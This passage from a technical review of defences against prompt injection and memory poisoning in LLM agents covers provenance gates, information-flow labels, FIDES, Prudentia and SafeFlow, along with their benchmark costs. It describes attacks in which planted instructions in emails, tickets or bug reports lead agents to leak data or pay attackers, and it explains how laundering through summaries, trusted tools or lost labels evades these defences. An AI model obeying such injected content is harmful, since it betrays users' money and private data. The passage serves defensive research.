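They also tested live models on a document that an agent summarised into memory in one session and recalled in the next. gpt-5.3-codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16 per cent.

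The defence adds little computing time. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries about 0.7, whereas a model call takes hundreds. A bigger problem can be that the user's task still fails. In six banking tests with a deliberately gullible agent, refusing the attacker's payment stopped every attack, but the agent completed the user's task in only two, no more than without a defence. When the gate could replace the attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill, the agent completed the task in four.

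The weak point is the links between memory entries and their parents. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, which marks too much as untrusted. A second model can instead judge how much each parent influenced the new entry, but this takes an extra model call for each write, and the scores may fall along a chain of entries. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose scores start at 0.9 and fall by 30 per cent at each step: 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth link is ignored, so the last entry has no recognised parent and MemLineage treats it as trusted by default. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocks instructions that the user stored directly.

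*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested its own version of this approach on eight models, and 47 per cent of laundering attacks succeeded. Some worked because the agent's summary lost its link to the web page. Others used a trusted tool to repeat the attacker's content, so the link led to a trusted source. In a smaller test on three models, a stricter default stopped all attacks that relied on summaries but let through 74 per cent of those that used tools. It also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. The criticism applies mainly to links that a model judges. Ouyang and Hou's main tests used the simpler method, which gives an attacker no score to manipulate.

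The paper instead uses the channel-based labelling from the guest-list example, which keeps untrusted content marked as untrusted through every summary and tool. An agent can act on an untrusted value only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. Without the option of corroboration, task success fell from 96 to 77 per cent. In a test with Mem0, an existing memory product that rewrites what it stores, the attack success rate fell from 50 per cent to zero. The rewriting did no damage because the authority records were kept outside Mem0.

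This guarantee, too, depends on labeling each channel correctly when data arrives. If a company had registered its own ticket system as a trusted tool, the instructions in Costello's ServiceNow ticket would have counted as trusted.

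## Can labels be enforced across a whole system, and at what cost?

The memory gate guards one point in a pipeline, where a stored note leads to an action. Information-flow control extends the idea to everything an agent reads and does. Software labels data when it arrives, carries the labels along as agents use the data, and checks them before each action. Dorothy Denning worked out the theory for ordinary computer systems in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976).

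### Labels, a combining rule and a check

A simple label has two parts, (i, R). The first part, i, is T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. The second, R, is the set of people who may read the data. The combining rule from the guest-list example then covers trust and secrecy in one formula:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂), where i = U if i₁ or i₂ is U, and i = T otherwise

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining labels. Only people who may read both sources may read the result.

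Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the second half with an example in which, as in the classified-data scenario, nobody is attacking the system. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales, which only Alex and Priya may read. Another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet. Once the assistant has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read its reply: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. It therefore can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

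Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. The second permits the agent to send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data. For tools that send data, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires the call to satisfy only one of these policies. A user can then deliberately send a secret document to someone who isn't a permitted reader, but a stranger's email can't make the agent do so. The guest-list email violates both policies, because the address came from an untrusted comment and the stranger isn't a permitted reader of the list.

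### How FIDES keeps the planner untainted

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these checks into FIDES, a planner that uses a language model to decide which tool an agent calls next. A basic planner adds every tool result to the model's context, so one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. The policy then blocks every consequential action that follows. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email out of the context.

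Take a user who asks the agent to read three emails and add a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The user's request enters the planner's context with a trusted label.
2. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES compares the label of each returned field with the label of the context. It stores the untrusted fields in variables and shows the planner only their names, such as "#read_emails_0".
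3. The planner asks a second, quarantined model whether the variable contains a meeting request. This model has no tools, and software restricts its answer to yes or no.
4. The planner opens the answer. It came from untrusted data, but it carries at most one bit of information, and a policy can make an exception for so small an amount.
5. The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable. The planner passes the variable's name to the calendar tool, and FIDES fills in the contents after the planner has chosen the call.

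An instruction hidden in an email never reaches the model that chooses the actions, but it can still mislead the quarantined model, which might extract a false date or return an empty summary. A policy can guard against this by requiring the action's arguments to be trusted too, but that would block this calendar entry. For a message to a colleague, Costa et al. suggest requiring a trusted recipient while letting the text depend on untrusted content.

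Some tasks require the planner to read the text. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, the planner can't know which tools it needs until it has seen them. FIDES lets the planner open the variable, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policy restricts later actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also hides untrusted data from the planning model but is stricter. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan can't depend on tool results obtained along the way, so CaMeL could not read the list and then devise ten new steps.

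### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without attacks; the last column is the unweighted mean of the other four.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
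|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Hiding data in variables thus recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic planner with checks grew to 16 points. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making needless calls, which newer models presumably do less. Better models won't recover the rest, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent.

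Costa and colleagues reached zero successful attacks on FIDES only after inspecting and reclassifying three that AgentDojo's scoring had counted as successful. They excluded, for example, attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's plan, though a user might well object to those. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every field used in at least one of its attacks. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The test also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so it provides no evidence about how safe that exception is.

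Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent overstates the burden of labels, because many agents must already ask a person before any consequential action. They counted the tasks each agent finished without any approvals. With o3-mini, an agent that always asks before such actions finished 24.3 per cent, FIDES 50.1 per cent, and their own agent, Prudentia, 59.1 per cent. Prudentia adds to FIDES a planner that is given the labels and policies and can plan around them. By this measure, labels save work, at least for an organisation that would otherwise insist on approvals, but they do less for one that would have let the agent act freely.

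### Do the labels survive a handoff?

In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. In Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an agent reads a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to post a secret file as a comment. The agent is allowed to open the file, but doing so makes its context private. The commenting tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks the user. By default, the software also hides untrusted tool results in variables, as the original FIDES does.

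Labels travel with tool results and messages inside an agent's run, and each check uses the combined label of everything the model has read so far in that run. Neither the announcement nor Microsoft's documentation explains whether, when one agent hands its work to another, the second agent starts with the first agent's label or a clean one. Handoffs are a standard feature of the framework, and Microsoft declared them stable in July 2026. Microsoft's *Design agent handoff message schemas* has developers describe the context to pass on in the agents' written instructions, so the model chooses what to include.

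Losing a label matters because, according to the documentation, unlabelled content counts as trusted and public. If a handoff dropped the label, the browsing agent's summary of a stranger's comment would arrive as trusted text. Unlabelled tool results default to "untrusted" in the documentation but "trusted" in the announcement. Both list them as public by default, so a forgotten label on a personnel database would leave its records unprotected. In its guidance on classified files, Microsoft warns that a badly configured agent becomes "a label-stripping mechanism".

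Labels can pass from one program to another if developers build a way to carry them. A Microsoft prototype puts them in the metadata fields of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) attaches them to files. It tracks which files and websites a command reads, then stores the combined label with any file the command writes. An agent that opens the file in a later session inherits the restrictions. On a set of office tasks, this cut approval requests per completed task by a factor of 5.8 compared with a permissive sandbox, while the completion rate fell by 7.9 percentage points.

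### Why restrictive labels spread

In all these systems, when a model reads ten documents and writes one sentence, nobody can yet reliably tell which documents influenced it. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so the sentence inherits every restriction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The more common name is label creep.

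Organising a workshop might take ten tool calls. The first two find a venue and check its price. The third reads the guests' confidential medical and dietary needs. Three later calls use this information to count the meals, order the catering and send the kitchen a list of allergies. The other four reserve a projector, draft the agenda, publish it and post directions online.

If a single orchestrator receives every result and writes every instruction, its context becomes confidential at call three and stays confidential. Calls three to ten then carry the label (8 out of 10), and the policy blocks the public agenda even though the agenda contains no health information. If the agent that reads the medical needs instead passes them directly to the catering agent, and other agents handle the rest, only that read and the three calls that use its result carry the label (4 out of 10). The shared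 orchestrator therefore restricts four calls unnecessarily, or 40% of the total.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, November 2026) measured this effect in a simulation without language models. The researchers generated random tasks, usually with 20 tool calls, and distributed the calls among 5 to 20 agents in networks of different shapes. Any agent that handled confidential data permanently kept the confidential label. As in the workshop example, lost utility was the share of calls that carried the label.

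Networks with more direct links lost less utility. Across nine networks, the rank correlation between density (the share of possible links that exist) and lost utility was −0.96. With four confidential calls out of 20, a star network with an orchestrator at the center lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal network for each task. A full mesh, in which every agent is linked directly to every other, matched the ideal.

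That 5 is far below the 40 in the workshop example, partly because the simulated orchestrator passes on no context when it starts an unrelated step. A real orchestrator writes its instructions after reading everything, so the simulation may understate the problem. It may also overstate it, because it counts every labelled call as a loss, although a policy would let many of them through. The ranking of the designs is therefore more informative than the percentages.

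Spreading the work over more agents also reduced the loss, because separate contexts keep the label from spreading. Giving the confidential tools to a few dedicated agents reduced it too. But someone has to monitor the links between agents. A full mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents have 10 and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal network can't remove the label from calls that actually use the confidential data. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss and that systems will also need safe ways to relax labels.

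### Ways to relax the labels

One approach is to inherit labels only from the inputs that influenced the model's response. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2025), as described by Costa and colleagues, searches for a smaller set of such inputs, then has the model generate the response again from those inputs alone. For the workshop agenda, the second version would leave out the medical data, so it could be published freely.

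Rewriting the response makes this method fairly safe. If the method misjudges which inputs mattered, the new response may be worse, but it can't copy a secret from a document the model no longer sees. Systems that only estimate influence and keep the original response lack this protection, as the fading scores of MemLineage's simulated judge showed. The method can't help when the task needs the restricted input, so the catering order would remain confidential. Siddiqui and colleagues also didn't test their method inside agents.

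*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels, which would record how much information an output carries about each source. Researchers could estimate this by removing or changing an input and observing how the model's actions change. The paper offers this as a research direction, without results. But the amount of information is a poor guide to the harm it can cause. The stranger's email address was a tiny part of the venue summary, yet it determined who received eighty names and phone numbers.

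FIDES's yes-or-no answers are a simpler version of the same idea, with a firm upper limit instead of an estimate. Each answer carries at most one bit, which gives an attacker little influence but may be enough if the question is whether to pay an invoice. The limit applies to each answer separately. Ten answers can steer the agent to any of 1,024 outcomes, so a policy would need to track the number of answers.

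Declassification lets someone with the authority to do so deliberately relax a label. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for untrusted data before the planner reads it. For the email with ten to-do items, the user answers one question instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini on AgentDojo, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent compared with 75.7 per cent).

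Asking for fewer approvals carries a risk, because a user who overlooks a hidden instruction approves it along with the rest. Approving actions one by one would give the user another chance to notice it, though perhaps not a good one. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users accept about 93 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. To protect private data, Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, prompts the user about each disclosure instead of allowing a general release, because whether it is right to share a private fact depends on the recipient and the occasion.

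*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, July 2026) copies labels whenever one agent delegates to another, sends it a message or summarises something for it. It holds back irreversible actions until a program has examined the path through the whole workflow. The program releases an action only if the task requires it, the target is authorised and the path matches no forbidden pattern, such as a password being sent to an outside address.

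On 440 harmful workflows from four benchmarks, the attack success rate fell from 69.3 per cent without a defence to 12.7 per cent with one. Completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95 to 91 per cent. When the researchers let only three of the seven labels cross between agents and left the rest of the system unchanged, the attack success rate rose to 22.8 per cent. This is fairly direct evidence that losing labels at handovers makes attacks more likely to succeed. However, the labels mostly describe dangerous operations, such as reading credentials or sending data outside, rather than who wrote a text, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a pipeline can keep a stranger's words separate from the user's.

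SafeFlow also lacks the firm guarantee that FIDES provides when its labels are correct. A language model helps to assign the labels and reconstruct what each agent was doing, so SafeFlow can reach different decisions about the same workflow. Attacks designed to hide the evidence succeeded 22.7 per cent of the time on average, and one standard jailbreak technique raised the rate to 32.3 per cent. The defence added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. It also depends on a complete log. If the log omits the link between reading a secret and sending an email, the two steps look unrelated and plausible, and SafeFlow may release the email.
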